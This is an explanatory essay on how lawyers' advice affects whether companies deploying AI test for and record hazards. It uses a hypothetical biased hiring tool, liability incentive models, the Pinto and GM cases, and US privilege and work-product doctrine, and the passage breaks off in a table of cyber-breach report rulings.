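# How legal advice shapes safety practice in companies that deploy AI

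## What do lawyers decide when a company deploys AI?

When companies use AI systems to screen job applicants, price loans or answer customers, lawyers tell them which laws apply, what to test before launch, what to put in writing and who may read it. People disagree about whether this advice makes the systems less likely to harm someone or only makes the company less likely to lose in court afterwards. Some critics suspect that it discourages companies from recording dangers they already know about. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the other side in a lawsuit can demand a company's internal papers. Much of it concerns cybersecurity, privacy and employment, where lawyers faced these questions well before they did in AI.

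A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations or offers it to the public, whether or not it built the system. A developer builds one. The European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, makes a similar distinction. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", while a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. One company can be both, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its list of deployers' duties. A deployer that buys its system usually cannot inspect how the developer trained it. Apart from the vendor's assurances, its knowledge of the hazards comes largely from the tests it chooses to run and the complaints it chooses to collect, so advice about testing and record-keeping strongly affects what it knows.

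### Who gives the advice, and whom they answer to

A company's lawyers are called counsel. In-house counsel are employees, led by a general counsel or chief legal officer, while outside counsel work for a law firm that the company hires, often for a single matter. Both owe their loyalty to the organisation, not to the manager who asks for advice. The North Carolina State Bar's rule, which follows a national model, applies this duty to any lawyer "employed or retained by an organization".

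The same rule leaves the decision to launch a risky product with management. According to its official commentary, decisions about policy and operations, including seriously risky ones, are "not as such in the lawyer's province". A lawyer must act on learning that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the company substantially. The lawyer must normally refer the matter to higher authority in the company, up to the board if necessary. A lawful hazard that threatens only outsiders creates no such duty, although the lawyer is free to raise it. The duty also depends on what the lawyer knows. A lawyer "cannot ignore the obvious", but a fault may not be obvious if nobody has measured it.

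Lawyers who advise a company can come to treat the managers who brief them as the client. Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, called this mistake of equating the organisation with its senior managers the "Managerialist Fallacy". Reporting lines make it an easy mistake. In the Association of Corporate Counsel's *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey* (2026), which had 1,049 participants from 43 countries, 84% of the chief legal officers reported directly to the chief executive. About 79% almost always attended board meetings, but that is a weaker link than reporting to the board, and only 52% to 54% in recent years have also had a direct reporting line to it, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *New Survey Informs Board Oversight of Chief Legal Officers*. Of those who did not report to the chief executive, 42% reported to the finance chief, which sets legal compliance against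 cost control. Outside counsel are further removed from the company's hierarchy, though they depend on it for their next instruction.

Compliance officers, who need not be lawyers, check that the company follows the law and its own rules. People have long disagreed about whether they should work under the general counsel. The inspector general of the US health department advised in 2023 that a compliance officer should neither lead nor report to the legal function, and should answer to the chief executive or the board. Shirley (2023), in *New OIG Guidance*, welcomed the advice and observed that, anecdotally, most companies outside health care do the opposite. The guidance is not binding and covers only health care. The Association of Corporate Counsel found that 64% of chief legal officers oversee compliance, so in many companies the executive who must defend the firm in court also supervises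 the people who look for its violations.

Several of these teams have taken on AI work at the same time. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, found that 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance work. US prosecutors have also given compliance staff more work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions that prosecutors may ask when they decide how to treat a company under criminal investigation. It now includes questions about how the company assesses the risks of AI, what controls keep a system to its intended purpose, and who is accountable for its use. Nicodemus, the editor of a compliance trade magazine, thought the questions appeared to make compliance teams responsible for the safe use of AI in their firms. Prosecutors also ask where the compliance function sits in the company and why the company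 put it there, but they don't prescribe an answer.

### The retailer's hiring tool

In a hypothetical case, a retailer buys a tool that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview. Before the launch, a personnel analyst runs old applications through the tool, and it passes 50% of the men and 35% of the women. The analyst emails the head of personnel: "The tool is screening out women. We should not launch it like this." That email is a hazard record, meaning any written statement inside a company that its AI system can cause, or has caused, a particular harm.

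A retailer with an AI governance programme (the policies, reviews, tests and monitoring a company applies to its AI systems) would also produce more formal documents.

| Document | What it contains | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Each AI system in use, its purpose and the person responsible | An entry for the hiring tool and its vendor |
| Impact assessment | Whom the system affects, what could go wrong, what the company plans to do about it | A passage on discrimination against applicants |
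| Test or red-team report | Measurements of the system, or the results of deliberately trying to make it fail | The pass rates for men and women |
| Incident log | Failures and complaints after launch | A rejected applicant's complaint |
| Board summary | The risks that management brings to the directors | A line about the hiring tool, or nothing |

Few companies design these documents from scratch. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* gives the impact assessment as a common example, with companies adding questions about AI to the privacy forms they already use. In Europe, the law will require some of the records. Taylor Wessing explains that once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, deployers will have to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and in some cases register in an EU database. Lawyers there will have less say over whether a record exists,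 though they will still have a good deal of influence over its contents.

Lawyers can affect the retailer's papers at five points, and the first is the decision whether to run the test at all. A lawyer may insist on the test because discrimination law applies to the tool no matter who built it. A lawyer may also warn that having a bad result on file is dangerous unless the company is ready to act on it, and a busy personnel department may take that as a reason to delay testing.

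If the personnel department orders the test, the report is an ordinary business document, but if counsel orders it in order to give legal advice, the company may later claim attorney-client privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications made to get or give such advice. In-house lawyers often give business advice too, so UMKC School of Law's *Special Issues for Corporate Counsel* warns them to keep the two separate to protect the privilege.

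Lawyers' changes to wording are harder to judge from outside. Suppose counsel changes "the tool is screening out women" to "selection rates differ by sex and need further review". The change could be a correction, since an analyst with one batch of old applications may not know why the rates differ, but it could equally make a justified warning sound less urgent. The test is whether the head of personnel still understands that the launch should wait.

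Counsel also advises on who receives the report and how long the company keeps it. The vendor might be able to repair the tool if it saw the figures, but sending them outside the company can forfeit the privilege. A short distribution list lowers the chance of a leak, but it also makes the report less likely to reach someone who can fix the fault. Companies routinely delete old files on a schedule, but a court can punish a company that destroys relevant files after it should have expected a lawsuit.

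Much of this work happens early. In the Association of Corporate Counsel's survey, 74% of chief legal officers said they give proactive strategic advice, and the association concludes that many companies now bring lawyers in when a project begins. The survey covers legal departments in general and relies on self-reports. It shows that lawyers are often involved, but not what they say about AI tests.

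### Why a sentence in an email can matter in court

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other asks for. The federal rule, printed in William & Mary's *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, lets a party obtain anything relevant to a claim or defence, even if it would not be admissible at trial, provided that it is not privileged and the request is proportionate to the case. Discovery covers emails, chat messages and abandoned drafts, so a rejected applicant's lawyer may obtain the analyst's two sentences.

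Negligence is the basic civil claim for carelessness. According to FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?*, the person suing must prove duty, breach of duty, causation and damages. The usual test for breach, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, is what a reasonable and prudent person would have done in the same circumstances. That test considers whether the harm was foreseeable, and a written warning is good evidence that somebody foresaw it. An applicant the retailer rejected would more likely sue under employment discrimination law, which has its own tests, but the email would be subject to discovery either way.

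Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The plaintiff ordinarily has to show something worse than carelessness, such as malice or a conscious disregard of danger. A company's own words are often the best available evidence of this.

A Los Angeles trial in March 2026 shows how such words reach a jury, although it concerned the design of social media and not a deployer's AI system. A young woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression and anxiety. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million in social* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed jurors internal documents from Meta, Instagram's owner, one of which read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found malice or highly egregious conduct, Fortune (2026) reported, and after a further stage of the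 trial it added $3 million in punitive damages. The verdict followed weeks of testimony, and nobody can say how much that one sentence contributed. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by July Meta and Google were both appealing (630 KHOW, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

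Commentators expect AI cases to go the same way. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, predicts that records of internal warnings, testing and product decisions will shape what judges and juries find, and that the exposure could extend to firms that merely use AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They expect general counsels to press for less candor, which they call the rational legal move. They also report the opposing view, that a company which spoke openly of dangers and worked to reduce them will have a defence. Their column is a forecast, mostly about developers, and they give no example of a lawyer toning down a safety document.

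### Four versions of the charge, and a rival

Some people complain that lawyers steer companies towards documentation and away from safety. The complaint covers four kinds of conduct, and evidence of one does little to prove the others.

On legal advice, the retailer might skip the test, or test the tool's speed and accuracy without comparing men with women. Good evidence of this would be tests that companies planned and then dropped after legal review, or a fall in testing wherever plaintiffs gained easier access to results. A missing test proves little by itself, because cost or ignorance could also explain it.

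A company might check its AI system for a fault but avoid putting the findings in writing. An analyst runs the figures and reports them by telephone. Evidence of this practice would include staff instructions to avoid certain words or to "call, don't email", interviews with people who received those instructions, or drafts containing warnings that the final text omits. The company may still fix the fault, but the next head of personnel will have no record of why the change was made.

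Third, the retailer might write everything down under privilege. The record may then be franker than an ordinary report, and what matters is who gets to read it. Distribution lists would help show this, as would testimony from engineers and managers about whether they learned enough to act.

Or the company might offer reassurance instead of repairing the tool. It might adopt a fairness policy, set up a committee and give the board a favourable summary, while the tool still passes 35 women for every 50 men. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. To detect it, a researcher has to compare paperwork with outcomes and find companies whose paperwork grew while their pass rates did not change.

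The rival hypothesis is that lawyers make companies look for problems and fix them. On this view, the retailer's lawyer demands the test, explains what a discrimination suit would cost, and advises against launch until the gap closes. The law gives lawyers some reason to behave this way. Under U.S. Department of Justice guidance, if a compliance programme found misconduct in time for the company to correct and report it, prosecutors should treat that as strong evidence that the programme works. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) still based its advice to clients on that guidance in March 2026. But the guidance applies to criminal cases, and a biased hiring tool is normally a civil matter. For civil trials, Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* urges companies that deploy autonomous systems to document their risk controls, because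 jurors may treat a system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable. Companies that follow this advice would write more about their controls, but they could do so thoroughly while recording very little about their hazards.

Evidence for the rival account would have to show that legal advice changed companies' decisions. Prosecutors already ask whether compliance concerns have ever led a company to stop or modify a deal. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be launches that companies delayed, narrowed or cancelled after legal review, and measured outcomes that were better at firms where lawyers took part than at similar firms where they did not.

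The accounts can overlap. A lawyer who puts the retailer's test under privilege restricts who may read it, but may also be the only reason the retailer agreed to run it. The advice should therefore be compared with what the company would have done without it, which is seldom on record. Legal advice is confidential, and the advice that surfaces in court comes from disputes, so it is a poor sample of ordinary practice. Even a visible fix may not reduce the harm. If the retailer follows its lawyer's advice to drop the tool and return to human screeners, any future lawsuit won't involve the AI, but women are better off only if the screeners pass them at a higher rate than the tool did.

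## Does writing down a known hazard raise or lower a company's liability?

Whether a written warning raises or lowers a company's liability depends mostly on what the company does next. If the retailer's head of personnel reads the analyst's email, "The tool is screening out women", and launches the tool anyway, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use the email to show that the company knew. If the head of personnel instead holds back the launch, gets the vendor to repair the tool and files the new pass rates, the same email helps the retailer show that it found the fault and corrected it.

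Proof of knowledge matters most when a plaintiff asks for punitive damages. California's test for them depends on what the defendant knew. The California Supreme Court applied that test to a drunk driver in 1979, and the state's legislature later made it stricter.

A record can also prove reasonable care. Negligence law doesn't require every possible precaution, and courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If a company wrote down a hazard, estimated the cost of the repair and explained why it chose a cheaper safeguard, it has evidence from the time of the decision. Without that record, it would have to rely on what its managers remember years later, and a jury may not believe them.

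### What a company should have known

Staying ignorant is only a partial defence. In a negligence case, the plaintiff can usually rely on constructive knowledge, meaning what the company should have known, even if no one there knew it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. It also said they had a duty to test their products and to do more research when the dangers were greater. Where such a duty applies, failing to test is itself careless.

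A company also cannot rely on industry custom as a defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly did without one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a deployer might lose a case over an untested hiring tool even if none of its competitors test theirs.

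It is less clear how far a duty to test extends to deployers. *Borel* concerned companies that made the product, whereas the retailer bought its hiring tool from a vendor. For some claims, though, the retailer's knowledge hardly matters. In a disparate impact claim under US employment law, an applicant must show that a hiring practice screens out one group more than another, but doesn't have to prove that the employer knew or intended this. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but that is hard to show for a tool nobody has tested.

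Destroying records is riskier than never having them. If a company deletes emails that it should have kept for a lawsuit, and a federal court finds that it meant to deprive the other side of them, the court can tell jurors to presume that the emails were unfavourable to the company. It can even decide the case against the company. But the rule doesn't penalise an employee for never taking a note, so a company that worries its records could be used against it has a reason to prevent them from being created.

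Ignorance therefore still helps a defendant somewhat. Without an email showing that the retailer knew of the hazard, an applicant may need expert witnesses and a long argument about industry standards to prove that it should have known. Punitive damages are also less likely, because it is hard to argue that a company consciously disregarded a danger it had never noticed.

### The price of finding out

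Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, used an economic model to study when the threat of liability gives people good reason to investigate the risks they create. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise the result as showing that strict liability does this well. A strictly liable company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it bears the full cost of investigating too little.

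Under negligence, how much a company investigates its risks depends on the details of the rule. A company will investigate if courts expect it to have investigated as far as was worthwhile, or judge it as though it had. Other versions of the rule can lead to too little investigation or too much. A company may investigate too much because meeting the standard of care frees it from liability altogether, so learning how to meet that standard can be worth more to the company than to society.

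A hypothetical example shows how a company can end up investigating too little. A deployer is about to launch a system that has a 20% chance of containing a hazard. If the hazard exists and isn't fixed, it has a 10% chance of causing a $20 million loss. A test that always finds the hazard costs $50,000, and a complete fix costs $1 million.

If the company neither tests nor fixes, society's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $400,000. Fixing without testing would cost $1 million. Testing, and fixing only if the test finds something, costs $50,000 plus 0.2 × $1 million, or $250,000, which leaves society $150,000 better off than doing neither.

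The company has to consider only its own expected payments. If a company that doesn't test escapes liability 70% of the time, because victims never learn the cause or cannot prove what it should have known, it expects to pay 30% of $400,000, or $120,000. If it tests, leaves any hazard unfixed and pays double damages because the report proves that it knew, it expects to pay $50,000 plus 0.2 × 0.1 × $40 million, or $850,000. The strict liability figures below assume that every victim sues and recovers ordinary damages.

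| The company's choice | Cost to society | Cost to the company under negligence | Cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $400,000 | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| Test, and fix any hazard | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Test, but leave any hazard unfixed | $450,000 | $850,000 | $450,000 |

Once a bad test report is on file, the company will fix the hazard, because the fix costs $1 million and leaving the hazard in place would cost an expected $4 million in double damages. But a company that considers only its own costs will foresee this and decline to order the test, since it would face costs of $120,000 without the test and $250,000 with it.

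If the analyst instead tests the system, finds the hazard and reports it only by telephone, the company keeps its 70% chance of escape. Leaving the hazard alone then costs an expected $600,000, which is $400,000 less than the fix. In this example, the company knows about the hazard either way but repairs it only if it is on record.

Cheaper testing would not change the decision. Even if the test were free, the company would expect to spend $200,000 on fixes if it tested, compared with $120,000 in total if it didn't. Higher punitive damages would not help either, because a company that tests will fix the hazard and never pay them. Testing becomes cheaper only if a company that doesn't test has less than a 37.5% chance of escaping liability.

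Strict liability lowers an untested company's chance of escaping liability by making its knowledge irrelevant. A duty to test can also lower it. If courts treated the missing test as negligence and this cut the chance of escape to 30%, staying ignorant would cost $280,000 and the company would test. A legislature could also encourage testing by offering a safe harbour to companies that test and fix the hazards they find.

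All these rules depend on victims suing. Shavell noted in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that liability gives weaker incentives when injurers may never be sued or may be unable to pay in full. If only half the victims in the example sued, even strict liability would cost the untested company just $200,000, and it would skip the test.

Insurance can further weaken a company's incentive to learn about its risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that a risk-averse company without insurance still has reason to learn, but an insured one may prefer not to. Learning exposes the company to what they call classification risk, the possibility of discovering that its activity is dangerous and will cost more than it had hoped. A company that stays uninformed can insure against that uncertainty. The effect is limited because insurers often raise premiums for customers with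 a record of losses.

Real companies also test because they don't want to hurt people or lose customers, and real tests miss hazards and raise false alarms. The whole result depends on the 70% figure, which is an assumption.

### Ford's crash tests and the misremembered memo

The best-known story about a damaging safety record comes from *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a California Court of Appeal case about a 1972 Ford Pinto that stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw was severely burned. After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award, though people often quote the original figure. The appeal court ordered Ford to pay $3.5 million, according to Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times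 Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010).

The popular story that Ford calculated it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to repair the car is based on a real memo, whose table Mother Jones (1977) printed. The table's heading refers to fuel leaks in a rollover test, not to rear-end collisions, and the table covers 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks. It lists 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million. It compares this total with the $137 million cost of an $11 change to each vehicle.

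Gary Schwartz, a law professor, argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that people misremember the document. Ford prepared it for NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates car safety, to argue against a proposed rule. The figures covered the whole industry, not what Ford expected to pay Pinto victims, and the value of a life came from the agency. Schwartz also corrected exaggerated claims about the number of deaths. A writer at the trade magazine WardsAuto acknowledged repeating the exploding-Pinto story before learning of Schwartz's work.

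Ford's own crash tests are better evidence of what it knew. According to CaseBriefsCo's summary of *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, Ford ran a Pinto into a fixed barrier at 21 miles per hour before production began. The impact tore the fuel neck from the tank, and a bolt head punctured the tank. In at least one test, fuel entered the driver's compartment.

Without those results, Ford might have avoided the $3.5 million in punitive damages but not the compensation, because California already held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The punitive award was about 1.4 times Grimshaw's compensation, so a lawyer might conclude that Ford would have been better off without the results. But Ford could also have used them to strengthen the tank before it sold the car.

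The memo's history gives lawyers a better reason for caution. Negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and Ford made that kind of comparison for a regulator. Yet the public took the memo's table as proof that the company had put a price on its customers' lives. A deployer's lawyer who has read about the Pinto may well advise against writing down such a calculation, even an honest one that would help explain the company's decision.

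### The words General Motors avoided

In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million older small cars because of faulty ignition switches. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, stalling the engine and disabling the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags. At the time, GM blamed the fault for 13 deaths. It had taken more than a decade to report the fault, and it hired Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why. According to Michigan Public (2014), Valukas interviewed 230 employees and reviewed 41 million documents.

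Valukas (2014) wrote in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. That belief kept information out of the files, whether or not a lawyer had given such an instruction.

GM also taught its staff which words to use. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 training presentation, found by Valukas, that told employees to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", "safety" with "potential safety implications", and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

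The practice predated the presentation. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that an early draft of a service bulletin about the ignition switch said the cars could "stall", but the version GM sent to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005 left the word out. Valukas found that employees avoided words that might attract the regulator's attention.

Some of this advice is defensible. "Defect" also has a legal meaning, and an engineer may not know whether a fault meets it. But "stall" describes what the car did, and a dealer whose customer complained of stalling would look for that word in a bulletin.

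The wording was only part of what went wrong. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, blamed "a pattern of incompetence and neglect". Staff failed to connect the loose switch with airbags that did not open in crashes. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. It also reports that GM's lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages. So the lawyers responsible for GM's liability had been warned, and GM still did not recall the cars promptly.

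Valukas's firm, Jenner & Block, was already GM's outside counsel. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that the report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and accused him of omitting material showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. An article in ACC Docket, the magazine of a professional association for in-house lawyers, accepted some of the report's lessons but said that the report's other criticisms misunderstood what in-house counsel can do.

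The careful wording does not seem to have saved GM much money. In 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to resolve a federal criminal case over its concealment of the defect, and its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims.

### Whether documentation pays

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that companies in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. They think the incentive changes only if the law requires the records and outsiders can examine them. They would require AI developers to document risk assessments, monitoring after launch and serious incidents, among other things. Regulators would see the full documents and the public would see redacted copies. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of similar developers, which would make a missing test easier to notice.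 None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025 (six countries and the European Union) gave courts that power.

Their evidence that companies suppress records is thin. They quote a 2016 FindLaw page, which warns that an engineer's email about a design fault may later implicate the company, and cite *Grimshaw*. The page is an example of what lawyers advise, but it doesn't show how many companies follow that advice. *Grimshaw* shows why a company might fear its records, but Ford did run the crash tests and keep the results. GM is a better example of the behaviour they describe.

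Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They say US courts may treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable practice. Their main example is the AI risk framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. A developer that followed the framework and kept records of doing so could cite this in its defence. They also cite Decker and Rauhut, whose research on the civil nuclear industry drew on judges, attorneys and insurers. Decker and Rauhut concluded that good governance records can significantly reduce liability and make it easier to obtain insurance and finance.

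That research reports what experts expect and doesn't compare the results of lawsuits against companies with good and bad records. The nuclear and aviation industries also have regulators who demand and inspect safety documents, so those industries already meet the conditions that Casper and colleagues set. The framework can hurt a company as well as help it, because it recommends a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk, and Kierans and colleagues think a developer without such a plan may already be negligent.

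Both papers support more documentation, but they focus on different companies. In the worked example, a company that tests and fixes what it finds pays $250,000, while one that tests and does nothing faces $850,000. This supports the claim that a careful company benefits from its records. Casper and colleagues are more concerned about the company that never tests, which pays only $120,000.

Both papers are about developers, and the two histories are about carmakers. A deployer that never tests may escape liability more easily than a developer or a carmaker. Investigators can examine the wreck after a car crash, but an applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that the employer used one, and a single rejection doesn't show whether the tool passes men and women at different rates. Discrimination law may not require the applicant to prove what the employer knew, but the applicant still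 has to suspect the tool before bringing a claim.

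## What can a company keep secret by involving a lawyer?

A company in a US lawsuit can usually withhold what its employees told its lawyers to get legal advice, and what the lawyers advised. It usually cannot withhold the underlying facts, or the results of tests it would have run anyway. Courts have more trouble deciding whether a company can withhold a technical report that a lawyer commissions but the company also needs for practical reasons. Most rulings on such reports followed cyberattacks, but in May 2026 a federal judge in California ruled on a software company's bias tests of its hiring tools.

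### Whose advice the company wanted

Attorney-client privilege covers a communication between a client and a lawyer if the client made it to get legal advice, meant it to be confidential, and kept it confidential. The lawyer's reply has the same protection. In *United States v. Heppner*, the New York federal judge Rakoff (2026) listed these elements and noted that courts read the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of a case.

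When the client is a company, a court has to decide which employees count as the client. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the "control group" test, which some courts had used to limit the privilege to senior managers who could act on a lawyer's advice. Upjohn, a drug company, had sent its managers a confidential questionnaire about suspicious payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Court reasoned that employees below senior management can also get a company into serious legal trouble and often have the information its lawyers need. Under *Upjohn*, the retailer's analyst could report the hiring tool's pass rates to the company's counsel in confidence. The email the analyst actually sent isn't privileged, because it went to the head of personnel and didn't ask for legal advice.

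The U.S. Supreme Court said that the purpose of attorney-client privilege is "to encourage full and frank communication between attorneys and their clients". If the Court was right, secrecy can reduce harm, because employees will tell a lawyer about a hazard that they would not put in an ordinary memo, and the lawyer can then press the company to obey the law. But the privilege belongs to the company, so an employee cannot stop management from disclosing the conversation later. A nervous employee therefore has less reason to be candid than the Court suggested.

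Lawyers seldom know how to test software, so they hire people who do. The legal basis for extending attorney-client privilege to these experts is a tax case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, an accountant at a law firm, refused to tell a grand jury why a client had given him a statement of assets and debts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the privilege can cover an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's affairs. But the court also said, as quoted in Golding & Golding's *What is a Kovel Accountant*, that no privilege exists "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's". By the same reasoning, the privilege would not cover a statistician hired simply to learn whether the retailer's hiring tool works, even if a lawyer signs the contract.

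Many communications have both a legal and a business purpose. Most courts apply the primary-purpose test, which protects these communications only if their main purpose was legal advice. Judges vary in how strictly they apply it. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that some refuse the privilege on even limited evidence that a security firm also had another purpose in writing a document. California's state courts look instead at the dominant purpose of the relationship between the lawyer and the client.

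### When the company expects a lawsuit

Work-product protection lets a company withhold material that it or its lawyers prepared because they expected a lawsuit. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege because the other side can obtain the material by showing that they have a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship.

Federal courts use two versions of the rule. Courts on the West Coast apply the "because of" version, under which the company must have created the document because of the expected lawsuit, though the lawsuit need not have been its main reason. Courts in Virginia apply the "driving force" version, under which the lawsuit must have been the main reason. Under either version, judges often ask whether the company would have produced substantially the same document if it had expected no lawsuit. A report written for two reasons is therefore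 more likely to stay secret under the "because of" version, provided that the expected lawsuit changed its contents.

The expectation of a lawsuit must also be reasonable. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that work-product protection almost never covers security work done before a breach, because a company cannot reasonably expect a lawsuit over a failure that has not happened. The same problem applies to a bias test run before launch, so a company will normally need attorney-client privilege to withhold it. Work-product protection is more likely to cover a test that counsel orders after a rejected applicant threatens to sue.

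### Facts, and how a company loses protection

Telling a lawyer about a fact does not make it secret. For example, if a retailer uses an AI tool to screen applications, a plaintiff can ask for the applications and the tool's decisions and work out the pass rates for men and women. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke warn companies that opposing lawyers can question employees about what a system does, even if the employees learned it only from a privileged report. In *Gawel v. Radius Health, Inc.* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California held that a law firm's factual findings and its recommendations for fixing problems were not privileged where they did not contain the lawyers' own analysis.

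Still, a plaintiff has to know what to ask. A manager may truthfully remember that women did worse, but the table breaking down the results by job, age and month stays in the lawyer's files.

A company can also lose protection by showing the material to someone else, which lawyers call waiver. Disclosure to almost any outsider can waive attorney-client privilege, and some courts have suggested that sending the material to employees who don't need it can too. Work-product protection usually survives unless the material goes to an opponent. Exceptions exist for outsiders who share the company's legal interest. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a report to a regulator must then give it to private plaintiffs.

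Disclosing one document can waive protection for another. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2023 case in which a company disclosed a short version of an investigator's report. The court held that this waived work-product protection for the full report, because the short one had revealed the investigation's goals, scope, methods and findings. For AI, Eichen and colleagues advise that the safest course is to disclose little or nothing from a privileged red-teaming exercise to regulators or the public. That is sound advice for protecting the privilege, but it means that a regulator, or another company using the same model, may not learn of a weakness the exercise found.

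A company also waives privilege if it relies on the material in its own defence. Suppose the retailer tells a jury that it acted carefully because an audit found no bias. It must then let the applicant's lawyers examine the audit. A company can't keep a test secret and also use it as proof of care, and it often has to decide whether to run the test under privilege before it knows the result.

OpenAI recently fought over how far this kind of waiver extends. Authors suing the company for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted datasets of pirated books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI first said it had stopped using the datasets, then claimed its reasons were privileged. The authors argued that the company had put those reasons at issue by denying that it infringed wilfully. In November 2025, a magistrate judge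 (a junior federal judge who often handles discovery) ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege, but a district judge overturned the decision in February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026) reports that he held that OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege". Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* interprets the decision as distinguishing a company that merely denies wrongdoing from one that invites scrutiny of the legal advice it received.

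Under the crime-fraud exception, a court can refuse the privilege if the client used a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. The side that wants the documents must give the judge reasonable grounds to believe this happened. Advice about wrongdoing that is already over stays privileged. The authors suing OpenAI also made this argument, and the magistrate judge rejected it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025). But in 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied the exception to advice Meta's lawyers gave about research on teenagers. Some courts extend the exception to other serious misconduct, but carelessness is not enough, and launching a product with a known hazard is often merely careless.

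### Reports written after cyberattacks

In 2019 Capital One, a US bank, discovered that someone had stolen the data of 100 million customers. The next day it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank and the law firm signed a contract with Mandiant, a security company, that required Mandiant to investigate at Debevoise's direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise first, and the report then went to the bank's legal department, its board and dozens of technical employees.

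Capital One's customers sued over the breach, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report. The bank had already been paying Mandiant for almost identical services before the breach, at first from a budget for "business critical" spending. It had to show that it would not have commissioned essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and it could not. Schwarcz and colleagues found that the ruling led many lawyers to restrict such reports further, or to ask investigators not to write one.

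Courts applied similar reasoning to five other companies. Schwarcz and colleagues describe all of these rulings except Target's, which Eichen and colleagues recount.

| Company | What it wanted to withhold | Result | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark Hill, a law firm | A consultant's report on a breach of the firm's own systems | Refused, 2021 | The report gave security advice, and the firm shared it with its IT staff and the FBI |
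| Rutter's, a convenience store chain | A report on a suspected breach | Refused, 2021 | The contract was to find out whether a breach had happened, and the investigators worked with IT staff and reported directly to the company |
| Target, a retail chain | Material from an investigation that outside counsel directed | Granted, 2015 | Target ran a separate investigation for business purposes |
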